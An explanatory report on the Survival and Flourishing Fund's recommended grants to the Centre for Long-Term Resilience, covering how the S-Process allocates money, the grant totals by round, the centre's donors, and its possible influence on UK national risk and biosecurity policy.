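# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

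## What is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and how does the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grantees?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that advises the UK government on extreme risks, which have a low or uncertain probability but would cause national or global harm. Much of its work concerns artificial intelligence and biosecurity. The rest concerns government risk management, which is how the state identifies, ranks and prepares for serious risks of any kind.

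Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded CLTR under the name Alpenglow. Its legal name is still Alpenglow Group Limited (UK company number 12308171), and the earliest grant tables also use the old name. The better founding date is 2019, when the company was formed. Some secondary sources give 2021 instead, which fits the change of name.

CLTR's staff brief officials, publish reports and policy proposals, give evidence to Parliament and help place outside experts in government. This work has an effect only if officials accept the advice, and they may have heard the same advice from other sources. CLTR's effect is therefore much harder to measure than its income.

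Part of that income comes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has recommended grants to CLTR in seven rounds since 2021.

### A fund that recommends and donors who pay

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, recruits people to evaluate them and publishes the results, and donors then decide what to give. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. SFF says it started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received money from Tallinn for this purpose. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, set it up with Tallinn's support. Other donors have joined particular rounds, most recently the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz in 2026. SFF expects donors to distribute $63.64 million in connection with its 2026 Main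 Round, more than twice the upper end of its earlier estimate.

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announces a round, much of the recommended money may still be unpaid. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations. Grantees had already received $6.15 million of this as early grants, another $18.42 million awaited distribution, and almost all of the rest depended on grantees first raising money elsewhere. SFF also warned that some recommendations might never become grants if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to complete.

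### The S-Process, step by step

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", after software that lets donors and evaluators try out many ways of delegating the money before anyone commits any. It calls the evaluators "Recommenders" and the donors funding the round "Funders".

An organisation first submits a single form to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which serves as both its application and a request for a small early grant. Receiving the early grant guarantees the application a place in the round. Under the Fund's 2026 rules, a Recommender can add an application that hasn't received one, but over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had.

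SFF and the Funders invite a new group of Recommenders to each round, some of whom have served before. In 2025 there were twelve: six on the Main Track, three on a track for AI and freedom, and three on a track for AI and fairness. All of them could evaluate any eligible application.

Each Recommender then draws up a marginal value function for each applicant, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant has already been allocated in the round. The curve normally slopes downward, since an organisation meets its most pressing needs first. In early rounds Recommenders set only the value of the first dollar, the point at which further dollars become useless, and how sharply the line between them bends. This favoured applicants that asked for more. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who served as a Recommender in 2021 and 2024, recalls in *Thoughts on the Survival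 and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that an applicant asking for $500,000 almost automatically found it easier to get its first $100,000. He says a more flexible curve had partly fixed this by 2024. Recommenders could now build it from straight segments, and so could put a very high value on the first $100,000 and next to none on anything beyond it.

The algorithm then uses these curves to allocate money, taking the Recommenders in turn. At each turn, it gives the Recommender's next $1,000 to the applicant that their curves currently rank highest. The rankings account for money already allocated by any Recommender, so a grant from one lowers the value the others place on giving more to the same applicant. The turns continue until the budgets run out.

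These first results are provisional. The Recommenders meet, discuss their disagreements and change their curves, and the software recalculates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) had them choose topics for discussion by approval voting, in which each person may vote for as many topics as they like. The Recommenders' numbers become final when the last meeting ends.

The Funder works on a second set of curves, which express how much value it sees in deferring to each Recommender. These curves determine how much money each Recommender can allocate. The Funder can then adjust individual amounts, and can also make grants that the process did not endorse.

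### An invented example

In this invented example, two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $20,000 to allocate among three applicants, Archive, Beacon and Commons. Each turn moves $10,000 instead of $1,000 to keep the arithmetic short. The table shows the value per dollar each Recommender assigns to each applicant's first, second and third $10,000.

| Applicant | Recommender | First $10,000 | Second $10,000 | Third $10,000 |
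|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Ana | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Archive | Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beacon | Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beacon | Ben | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Commons | Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Commons | Ben | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Ana goes first and funds Archive, which she values at 10. Ben funds Beacon, which he values at 9. On their second turns, Ana still prefers Archive, now at 8, to Commons at 6, and Ben still prefers Beacon, now at 7, to Commons. This uses up both budgets, leaving Archive and Beacon with $20,000 each and Commons with nothing, although Commons is the only applicant that both Recommenders thought well of.

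A single judge who used the average of the two opinions would have split the same $40,000 differently, giving $20,000 to Commons and $10,000 each to Archive and Beacon. On average, the first $10,000 is worth 6 for Commons, 5.5 for Archive and 5 for Beacon. The second $10,000 for Commons is also worth 5, more than a second $10,000 for either of the others.

The result also depends on the size of the budgets. If Ana and Ben each had another $10,000, Ana would give hers to Commons, because a third payment to Archive is worth only 3 to her. Ben would then value a second $10,000 for Commons at 5 and fund it as well. An organisation that everyone mildly approves of can therefore receive money, but only after the favourites have been funded.

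The Funder's choice of whom to trust can also change the grants, even if nobody's opinion of the applicants changes. If the Funder gives Ana $30,000 and Ben $10,000, Beacon's grant falls by half and Commons gets $10,000 from Ana's last turn.

SFF intends the process to favour what at least one Recommender is excited to fund over what every Recommender is excited to fund, and it cautions readers against taking the recommendations as the group's average opinion. For the same reason, Zvi advises applicants that finding a champion matters most. This approach helps unusual projects, which often divide people and would rarely be funded by a committee that required broad agreement. The drawback is that a grant to CLTR, or to anyone else, may rest on the enthusiasm of one or two people while the others were indifferent or opposed. Recommenders who strongly object to a grant can have SFF mark it with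 an asterisk in the published table, but the grant still goes ahead.

Recent rounds have added a modest counterweight, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone else's. In 2025 it allocated about a tenth of the total. Neither it nor the Fairness Track gave CLTR anything that year. Nearly all of CLTR's recommendation came from the Main Track, with a small addition from the Freedom Track. Because every participant's curves depend on what others have already allocated, the simulated participant's zero may only mean that CLTR's more pressing needs were already met, or that other applicants ranked higher until the simulated budget ran out. It does not show that the average Recommender thought CLTR worthless, but it does show that the grant was not a sum the twelve Recommenders had agreed on together.

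Recommenders are unlikely to have traced CLTR's claims of influence back through government documents, because they had little time for each applicant. In 2024, Zvi and his fellow Recommenders had well over 100 charities to assess in three or four three-hour meetings, plus whatever time they could find in between. He read most applications once and looked at some of the linked documents. When he investigated an organisation properly, he usually spent 30 to 60 minutes on the phone with it. He was most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project or when he could verify an accomplishment himself, and he concedes that this favours insiders. His account covers one person's work in one round, and others may have looked into CLTR more closely.

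### What the labels on a grant mean

A Speculation Grant is the early grant that secures a place in the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 "Speculators", each with a budget for approving these grants, sometimes within a week of a request. The money is an advance on whatever the round later recommends, so the organisation then receives only the amount by which the recommendation exceeds the Speculation Grant. An organisation with a $40,000 Speculation Grant and a $100,000 recommendation should receive another $60,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, it keeps the $40,000 and gets nothing more. Adding the Speculation Grant to the recommendation in a grant table would count the same money twice.

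Speculators have a reason to approve grants they expect the Recommenders to like, because when a round ends, SFF replenishes each Speculator's budget according to how highly the Recommenders value the grants that person approved. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, the Recommenders rate it well, and the budget ends up at $249,000. A Speculation Grant followed by a recommendation is therefore weaker evidence than two independent endorsements would be.

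A Matching Pledge, which SFF introduced in 2025, is a Funder's promise to match donations that the grantee raises from others before a deadline. The applicant picks the rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar, and the Funder's own donations do not count towards the match. In *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, SFF gives the example of an applicant that wants its first $35,000 as an ordinary grant and up to $100,000 after that as a pledge. A $100,000 recommendation would then consist of a $35,000 ordinary grant and a $65,000 pledge. An organisation that raises only part of the sum can claim part of the pledge if the claim reaches $10,000 in a quarter. The pledge is not legally binding, and the Funder has the final say over payment.

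Asking for a pledge also improves an applicant's chances. The algorithm first runs without any matching, then estimates how much more good each applicant's money would do with outside donations. It multiplies the Recommenders' curves by that ratio and runs again. The size of a recommendation that includes a pledge can therefore partly reflect expected donations from others, as well as the Recommenders' opinion of the work.

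The "receiving charity" in SFF's tables is the charity that accepts the money on behalf of the grantee. SFF requires non-profit applicants to have charity status, or a host or sponsor that has it. CLTR's receiving charity has been Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away. Its name in the table shows how the payment was routed and does not mean that Founders Pledge chose CLTR or supplied the funds.

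The last column of the tables gives each grant's purpose, and CLTR's entries for 2023, 2025 and 2026 all read "general support", which means the grants are not tied to a particular project. CLTR can spend the money on salaries, rent, a biosecurity paper or a briefing on AI, and once it is in the general budget, outsiders can't tell which of these it funded. A Recommender may have favoured CLTR for its biosecurity work while the grant paid for an AI researcher, and a report published a month after a payment might have gone ahead on another donor's money. General support suits a small policy organisation, which has to move quickly when a minister asks a question or a bill comes up, but it means that outsiders can match SFF's grants only to CLTR's work as a whole, not to a particular report or policy change.

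## How much has the fund given the centre, round by round?

SFF has published recommendations worth $6,365,000 for CLTR over seven rounds. CLTR can collect $688,000 of this only if it raises money from other donors. The published total leaves out most of what Tallinn meant to pay in 2023. Including that money brings the total to $7,108,500.

The amounts in this table come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list of grants.

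| Round | Donor | Amount recommended | Conditions | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | Jaan Tallinn | $1,013,000 | None | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2021, second half | Jaan Tallinn | $885,000 | None | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2022, first half | Jaan Tallinn | $908,000 | None | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2023, second half | Future of Life Institute | $769,000 | None | Founders Pledge |
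| 2023, second half | Jaan Tallinn | $60,000 | Replaced by a larger Speculation Grant | Founders Pledge |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,083,000 | None | Founders Pledge, Inc. |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $527,000 | None | Founders Pledge, Inc. |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $38,000 | Matching Pledge | Founders Pledge, Inc. |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $429,000 | None | Founders Pledge, Ltd. |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $650,000 | Matching Pledge | Founders Pledge, Ltd. |
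| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $3,000 | None | Founders Pledge, Ltd. |
| **Total** | | **$6,365,000** | **$688,000 conditional** | |

Tallinn gave $5,593,000 of the total, or 88%. Nearly all the rest came from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that Tallinn co-founded and that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism was the receiving charity for the first three grants, and Founders Pledge has had that role since 2023.

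Neither CLTR nor Alpenglow appears in SFF's lists for 2019, 2020, the second half of 2022 or the first half of 2023. The lists include only successful applicants, so they don't show whether CLTR applied in those rounds. Two organisations with easily confused names received money in the first half of 2023: Norway's Centre for Long-Term Policy ($325,000) and the Center on Long-Term Risk ($1,327,000).

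### The missing money in 2023

For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list shows $829,000 for CLTR. CLTR's row in the fund's detailed table for the round also shows $226,500 from Lightspeed Grants and a Speculation Grant of $577,000.

Lightspeed Grants was a separate programme that ran at the same time, with different evaluators and Tallinn as its largest donor. It paid in two tranches, and SFF's full list seems to count only the second. For instance, a Czech-based research group received $231,500 from Lightspeed, $185,500 of it in the first tranche, and $12,000 from SFF. The full list shows $58,000, which is the $46,000 second tranche plus SFF's share. All of CLTR's Lightspeed money was in the first tranche, so the full list includes none of it.

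The Speculation Grant is harder to count. Under SFF's rule it is an advance on the round's recommendation, but CLTR had two that year, and the total depends on which the rule refers to. If the $577,000 counts as an advance on Tallinn's $60,000 alone, it replaces that sum and CLTR should receive $1,572,500 in all. If it counts as an advance on the combined $829,000, it adds nothing and CLTR should receive $1,055,500.

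SFF's own totals settle the matter. It reports that $2.51 million had already gone out in excess of the round's recommendations, through Speculation Grants and one direct grant from Tallinn to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Eight grantees in the table had early grants larger than the recommendations they replaced:

| Grantee | Recommendation replaced | Early grant | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
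| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $420,000 | $600,000 | $180,000 |
| MIT (Tegmark group) | $223,000 | $1,000,000 | $777,000 |
| Orthogonal | $55,000 | $275,000 | $220,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $1,000 | $13,645 | $12,645 |
| SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars | $345,818 | $885,000 | $539,182 |
| CLTR | $60,000 | $577,000 | $517,000 |
| Topos Institute | $4,000 | $70,000 | $66,000 |
| Wytham Abbey | $76,000 | $275,000 | $199,000 |
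| **Total** | | | **$2,510,827** |

The sum matches SFF's figure only if it includes CLTR's $517,000. Without CLTR, the excess would be just under $2 million. The intended total for CLTR that year was therefore $1,572,500, including $803,500 from Tallinn.

Tallinn was therefore still the larger donor in the round, if only just. The headline figures alone make it look as though he had almost stopped funding CLTR and the Future of Life Institute had taken over. SFF set its amounts after Lightspeed did, to avoid overfunding organisations that had applied to both, which may partly explain why the recommendation was as low as $60,000. The Future of Life Institute still showed substantial confidence in CLTR, giving it about half of the $1,548,000 it put into four organisations in the round.

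Anyone who prefers to leave Lightspeed out, since it was not an SFF programme, should use $6,882,000 as the seven-round total.

### Early grants and pledges since 2024

The same rule about early grants explains a smaller discrepancy in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $1,083,000 for CLTR, with a $110,000 Speculation Grant in brackets beside it. Some secondary sites add the two and get $1,193,000, which counts the $110,000 twice. The $1,083,000 includes the $110,000 that CLTR had already received, so $973,000 was still to come. SFF says that $3.99 million of the $19.01 million it recommended that year had already gone out as Speculation Grants. This matches the total of all grantees' Speculation Grants, each capped at the size of the grantee's recommendation, which is $3,986,720 and includes CLTR's $110,000.

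The 2024 recommendation was the third largest of the round, and CLTR was one of only three grantees to receive support from all three tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Nearly all of it, $1,037,000, came from the Main Track, with $8,000 from the Freedom Track, $10,000 from the Fairness Track and $28,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

In 2025 the recommendation fell by almost half, to $565,000. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $527,000 came from Main Track Recommenders and $38,000 from the Freedom Track. The total included a Matching Pledge of $38,000, which left an ordinary grant of $527,000. CLTR had already been awarded a $40,000 Speculation Grant, and deducting it reduced the ordinary grant to $487,000. The pledge and grant match the two tracks' contributions, but SFF's rules divide the total between grant and pledge without regard to tracks.

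No Recommender is on record as objecting to CLTR. In the first half of 2021, any of the six Recommenders could veto the group's endorsement of a grant, and nobody vetoed CLTR's, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Later rounds marked public dissent with an asterisk, and none appears beside CLTR's name in the announcements from 2022 to 2025. However, the seven recommendations were not fully independent, because some Recommenders sat on more than one panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) confirms that Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, sat on both panels in 2021. Zvi sat on the second 2021 panel and again in 2024 and 2025.

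The 2025 pledge should have been easy to claim. Tallinn offered to match every dollar CLTR raised elsewhere by 30 September 2026, so CLTR needed $38,000 from other donors to claim the full pledge. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s rules, that money could come from a large foundation and could even have been promised before the pledge, as long as it arrived afterwards. SFF's list still showed the $38,000 as a pledge in November 2026, but the list doesn't record claims, so this doesn't suggest that CLTR missed the deadline.

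The 2026 pledge matters far more because, at $650,000, it makes up 60% of that year's recommendation. How hard it will be to collect depends on the matching rate. CLTR would need to raise $162,500 at the most generous rate SFF allows, which is $4 for each outside dollar. It would need $650,000 at one to one, and $2.6 million at the lowest rate, which is 25 cents for each outside dollar. The standard deadlines run from 31 December 2026 to 30 September 2027, so if CLTR chose one of them, the pledge is still open.

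### A shrinking share of a growing fund

CLTR now receives a much smaller share of SFF's funding than it once did. Based on the round totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, its share was between 9% and 11% in each of CLTR's first three rounds, about 7% in 2023 with the missing money included, and 5% in 2024. In 2025 and 2026 it was under 2%, including pledges.

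Most of that decline comes from the fund's growth. The 2026 Main Round was more than six times the size of CLTR's first round. But the money CLTR can count on has also fallen, from $1,572,500 in 2023 to $1,083,000 in 2024, $527,000 in 2025 and $432,000 in 2026.

The Recommenders still saw good uses for more money at CLTR, even though it was losing out to applicants they ranked higher. After the 2024 and 2025 rounds, SFF reran its software with larger budgets to show other donors where more money could go. In SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), an extra $5 million would have brought CLTR another $180,000, and an extra $10 million another $370,000. In SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), CLTR would have received another $120,000 from an extra $5 million and $420,000 from an extra $15 million. That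 is between 2% and 3% of the additional money, compared with the 1.6% it received of the actual 2025 round.

### How much did donors actually pay?

SFF's pages are a better record of the grants it intended than of the payments made. Its announcements archive gives "total funding distributed" as $9.756 million for the first half of 2021 and $9.609 million for the second. These figures equal the sums of the recommendations in the two tables, and both tables came with a warning that some of the grants might not happen. The word "distributed" therefore doesn't prove that the money was paid.

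SFF's figures support payment to CLTR only for the Speculation Grants of 2023 and 2024, both of which are needed to reach the totals SFF describes as already distributed. These grants total $687,000, about a tenth of the $7.1 million. The $40,000 Speculation Grant of 2025 had probably also been paid by the time of the announcement, though SFF was still waiting to send out about $50,000 in such grants that year.

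Tallinn probably paid most of the rest. CLTR kept applying to the fund and SFF kept recommending it, which would be odd if large grants had gone unpaid. Still, it is safest to describe the $7.1 million as money that donors said they meant to give, with $688,000 of it subject to matching.

### Other donors and dependence on Tallinn

The other known grants to CLTR before 2024 were small by comparison. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects connected with effective altruism, gave $100,000. The Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the philanthropic adviser Longview Philanthropy, gave $150,000. Even if both grants fell between 2021 and 2023, Tallinn's $3,609,500 would still be 78% of the known grants for those years, and the Future of Life Institute's $769,000 another 17%. These percentages cover only publicly announced grants, so Tallinn's share of CLTR's total income would be lower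 if CLTR also had private gifts or other earnings.

CLTR's donors were also connected to one another. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute and supported it through SFF in 2020. SFF recommended $699,000 of his money for the EA Infrastructure Fund in the second half of 2021, and $522,000 for Longview in 2024. This doesn't mean that the three organisations' grants to CLTR were really Tallinn's, but it does mean that CLTR's early funding came from a small circle of people who knew one another and shared a concern with extreme risks. If Tallinn had lost interest in 2022, CLTR would have had few obvious alternative funders.

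This changed in August 2024, when Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, committed £4 million over three years (about $5.2 million at $1.30 to the pound). It also offered to match up to £3 million from other donors, pound for pound. In its three rounds from 2024 to 2026, SFF recommended at most $2,727,000 from Tallinn, counting every pledge in full. He had been by far the largest known donor, but now accounts for about a third of what the two have promised between them.

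It is unclear whether Tallinn's money helped CLTR draw on Open Philanthropy's match. According to Longterm Wiki, a website that collects material on organisations in this field, CLTR's notice of 10 October 2024 offered to match new or increased donations. Tallinn was already a donor, so only an increase in his giving could have qualified. His recommended grant in 2024 was $279,500 more than everything he meant to give in 2023, and over $1 million more than the misleading $60,000 figure. The first comparison is the more natural one, and under it only a quarter of the 2024 grant could have qualified.

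Money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is also unlikely to help CLTR claim Tallinn's 2026 pledge. SFF doesn't count a Funder's own donations, direct or indirect, towards the match. Moskovitz was a Funder in 2026, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving. If SFF applies its rule as written, money from CLTR's largest known donor won't count, and CLTR will have to raise the matching money elsewhere. Most of Moskovitz's support for CLTR goes through Coefficient Giving, so the $3,000 he gave through SFF is a poor guide to the total.

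CLTR has therefore become less dependent on Tallinn largely by depending on a second big donor. A three-year commitment gives it more security because it can hire people without waiting for the next round, whereas it has to win SFF's support again each time from a partly new panel. The 2026 pledge, which CLTR had to opt in to receive, pushes it to broaden its funding further. Both donors can have some influence without attaching conditions, because an organisation that expects to ask for money again has a reason to keep working on what its donors care about. This is a reason to look closely at what CLTR has done with the money, but it is not in itself evidence that donors have shaped its advice.

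## What did the centre change in UK policy on national risk and biosecurity?

CLTR was part of a broad and partly successful push for the UK to prepare better for national emergencies, but there is little independent evidence that it caused any particular change. The strongest case for its influence is the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, which CLTR proposed in 2021 and the government announced in 2023. The government did not adopt CLTR's most ambitious proposal, a Government Chief Risk Officer backed by an independent institute.

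### What "Future Proof" asked for

CLTR made its main proposals in June 2021, as the country was emerging from the Covid-19 pandemic. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) argued that public support for reform would fade along with memories of the pandemic, and set out what the government should do over the next 12 months. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had written a book on threats to humanity's survival, and his two co-authors ran CLTR. The three feared that ministers would prepare for another natural pandemic and neglect laboratory leaks and biological weapons, which could do more harm.

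Much of their criticism concerned the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's internal assessment of the most serious risks the country faces. They complained that it tended to leave out improbable and distant risks and lacked a proper assessment of how well the country could cope with a disaster. They also thought it unclear what officials meant by a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the version of each risk whose likelihood and impact the NSRA estimates. The National Risk Register, the public counterpart of the NSRA, had estimated that a new infectious disease other than flu could kill up to 100 people.

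The main remedy Ord and his co-authors proposed was the "three lines of defence", a model common in large companies. A small unit in the energy department, for example, would manage the risk of a long blackout from day to day. A Government Chief Risk Officer would check the unit's plans and hold its minister to account. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute, answerable to Parliament, would audit the whole arrangement. They estimated that these reforms would cost £8.3 million a year across government.

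On biosecurity, they wanted one body to be responsible for every kind of biological threat, and a Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring officials, scientists and companies together. They proposed a £3 million prize for software that could help doctors identify unknown microbes from the genetic material in a patient's sample. They also wanted companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen every order, so that nobody could buy the DNA needed to make a dangerous virus.

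### How to tell whether CLTR made a difference

The government published the Integrated Review, its strategy for security, defence and foreign policy, three months before *Future Proof* came out. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that it already promised a national resilience strategy that would cover unlikely but catastrophic events, and a stronger approach to biosecurity. An outside review of the NSRA was also under way. There would probably have been some progress on all three without CLTR.

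CLTR deserves credit for a policy change if it asked for that specific change before the government decided, the government then made it, and someone with no stake in CLTR's reputation connects the two. The connection matters because Covid-19 alone gave ministers strong reasons to act, and other groups wanted similar reforms. This test may miss some of CLTR's influence, since officials rarely record whose briefing changed their minds.

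It is also hard to separate CLTR's influence from that of its allies. Sam Hilton of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk contributed the risk management section of *Future Proof*, and Mercer and Dannreuther were research affiliates at the same centre. In *Three lines of defence*, Ord put the report's central proposal to a House of Lords inquiry under his Oxford affiliation, so the idea could reach Parliament without relying on CLTR's name.

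That inquiry led to *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which the government answered point by point. Two of the committee's members, the former defence secretary Lord Browne and the astronomer Lord Rees, had endorsed *Future Proof*. Their endorsements show that CLTR had access to influential people, but not that it had changed their minds. Rees, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre, was already concerned about extreme risks.

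SFF probably did not pay for much of *Future Proof*, since its first grant to CLTR came from a round held in the first half of 2021. If SFF's grants influenced risk policy, they did so mainly through CLTR's work after the report.

### Who changed the National Security Risk Assessment?

The government published its Resilience Framework in December 2022. It sets out three principles: people who deal with risks need a shared understanding of them, prevention is better than cure, and the whole of society has a part in resilience. *Future Proof* had argued strongly for prevention, but so had the Lords committee. The committee had also made the role of the whole of society one of its main themes, while *Future Proof* concentrated on central government.

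The Framework confirmed changes that officials had already made to the NSRA. When the Framework came out, the UK Government said it had updated the NSRA's method earlier that year to look further ahead and to draw on more data and outside challenge. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022) records these decisions.

Much of the detail came from engineers. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which then ran the NSRA, commissioned a review of the assessment's method in January 2021, five months before *Future Proof*. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* lists the review's 13 recommendations and says the government implemented many of them in the next NSRA. The table compares what each group wanted with what the government decided.

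| Subject | Ord and colleagues | Royal Academy of Engineering | Lords committee | Cabinet Office decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Criticised neglect of future risks but named no period | Review each risk as often as it needs | Five years, plus 15-year assessments for some risks | Up to five years where appropriate |
| Scenarios | Criticised the unclear "reasonable worst case" | A range for each risk | Several where a risk could take different forms | Several where this would reduce uncertainty and the response would differ |
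| Chronic risks, which build up slowly | No specific proposal | A separate but linked process | A 15-year assessment | A separate method |
| Vulnerability | Assess existing safeguards and crisis capabilities | Weigh impact against preparedness | Plot impact against vulnerability | Promised to consider a stronger focus |
| Outside challenge | An independent institute | Expert participation throughout | An independent office with expert advisers | Postponed a decision on the office |

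The Academy's proposals are the closest match on scenarios and chronic risks, and the Lords committee's are the closest on the time horizon. *Future Proof* identified some of the same problems but proposed less specific remedies for the NSRA.

The NSRA's horizon was lengthened from two years to five, but only for some risks. CLTR is said to have helped bring this about, though the documents suggest that others were responsible. The Lords committee proposed five years in December 2021, after seeing the NSRA and speaking privately to the responsible minister twice. The Cabinet Office then agreed to "up to 5 years". In explaining the new method, it named the committee and the Academy as outside contributors. It also said that several hundred people, including academic groups, took part in the wider review, so CLTR or its university colleagues may have influenced the change.

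CLTR tried again to shape the strategy shortly before the government replied. *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022) brought together CLTR and its allies at Oxford and Cambridge. It might have strengthened the case for a longer horizon, but it can't have given the Lords committee the idea, because it came out on 7 February, two months after the committee had asked for a five-year horizon.

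Looking five years ahead wasn't new either. The Lords committee notes that the 2017 National Risk Register had estimated the likelihood of a pandemic over the next five years. Lord Harris chairs the National Preparedness Commission, which campaigns for better crisis planning. In the hearing that produced the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023), he called two years "much too short" and said he seemed to recall full assessments that looked five and even 20 years ahead.

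The longer horizon also leaves out much of what worried CLTR. The Cabinet Office said its estimates for malicious risks became too uncertain beyond two years, and the 2023 public register uses five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for deliberate attacks. An attack with an engineered virus, one of the main fears in *Future Proof*, therefore can't get the five-year assessment available for a laboratory leak.

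The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) claimed no credit for the change. In its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, published the same week as the Framework, CLTR said that chronic catastrophic and existential risks needed a horizon of 15 to 25 years. James Ginns, CLTR's head of risk management policy, told the Joint Committee in March 2023 that the NSRA needed "15 years at least".

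There is a reasonable argument against going that far. The Academy warned that although short horizons may leave too little time to build defences, very long ones can make it unclear who should act. The Lords committee's combination of five years for most risks and 15 for a few would have partly met this objection, as would CLTR's suggestion of a separate register for the most extreme risks.

### A Head of Resilience instead of a Chief Risk Officer

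The Framework created a Head of Resilience, a Resilience Directorate to plan for the long term and a new ministerial committee on resilience. It also promised an annual statement to Parliament and clear ownership of every major risk, including catastrophic ones. CLTR called it "a welcome first step" and listed six areas for further work: longer time horizons, stronger oversight, more detail on vulnerabilities and funding, more prominence for extreme risks, more emphasis on adapting after a crisis, and British leadership abroad.

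The new post, Head of Resilience, resembles the Chief Risk Officer that CLTR had proposed, but CLTR said it could play a similar role only if it had real power to oversee departments and reported to an independent institute as well as to ministers. Ginns told the Joint Committee that neither the Chief Risk Officer post nor the independent institute had been created, and that the Framework was "not the fundamental step change" an earlier minister had called for.

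The disagreement was mainly about accountability. The government worried that a powerful central officer might weaken the responsibility of the departments that manage each risk. *Future Proof* had tried to avoid this by keeping ministers accountable for their own risks and having the Chief Risk Officer check their plans. Ginns argued that for a new pathogen, for example, someone outside the responsible department should check its preparations, and independent experts should scrutinise both. Without such checks, he argued, urgent business would continue to crowd out preparations for disasters that might never come.

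Others besides CLTR asked for this. The Lords committee wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Chief Risk Officer, and Ginns pointed out that the Joint Committee had also called for a Chief Risk Officer. Harris quoted a proposal that the former minister Oliver Letwin had made for his commission. It called for a body modelled on the Climate Change Committee, which advises Parliament on progress in cutting emissions. CLTR had suggested the same model in December 2022. If the government had created such a body, CLTR would have shared the credit with all of them.

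The government kept some of its smaller promises from the Framework. In December 2023 it gave Parliament its first annual statement on resilience, and a government progress report described new work on defining chronic risks. But its language about extreme risks had weakened. In July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, then the responsible minister, had spoken of the "prospects of humanity" in the face of AI, hostile acts and natural disasters. CLTR complained that the Framework gave such risks too little prominence. Ginns added that the 2023 update of the Integrated Review no longer stressed unlikely catastrophes as the original had. Extreme risks were the most distinctive part of CLTR's agenda, and they became less prominent in government policy even as general preparedness improved.

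### The Biological Security Strategy and DNA screening

The government had announced a review of its Biological Security Strategy before *Future Proof* appeared. The existing strategy, from 2018, was 48 pages long, with one page on implementation, and an expert told the Lords committee that the government had carried out very little of it by the start of the pandemic. The committee called for a new strategy with a plan for tracking progress. In March 2022 the Cabinet Office accepted this, but said it was already working on one and would publish it that year. The new strategy appeared in June 2023.

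CLTR was more closely connected to the Lords committee's work on biosecurity than to its work on the NSRA. The committee quoted Cassidy Nelson, a CLTR board member, and Piers Millett, who had both contributed to the biosecurity section of *Future Proof*. Nelson criticised the lack of testing early in the pandemic, and Millett said that simply implementing the 2018 strategy would close many of the gaps. However, both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on threats to humanity, and the committee could well have invited them even if CLTR hadn't existed.

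The 2023 strategy promised a system for monitoring biological threats, a minister to report to Parliament on progress and a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council. The council is CLTR's best claim to a specific policy change. The government created it two years after *Future Proof* proposed a body with almost exactly the same name and much the same purpose, which was to improve cooperation between government, universities and business.

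Even so, the name is not strong evidence that officials got the idea from CLTR. *Future Proof* suggested the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council as a possible model, and officials could have drawn on it independently. CLTR made its request before the government acted, so its influence is plausible, but no independent account confirms it.

CLTR can claim less credit for its other biosecurity proposals. It wanted one body to cover all biological threats and said the UK Health Security Agency might fill this role, but the government had already announced that agency. The Joint Committee had also called for a dedicated national biosecurity centre in December 2020, and the government had rejected the idea before *Future Proof* revived it.

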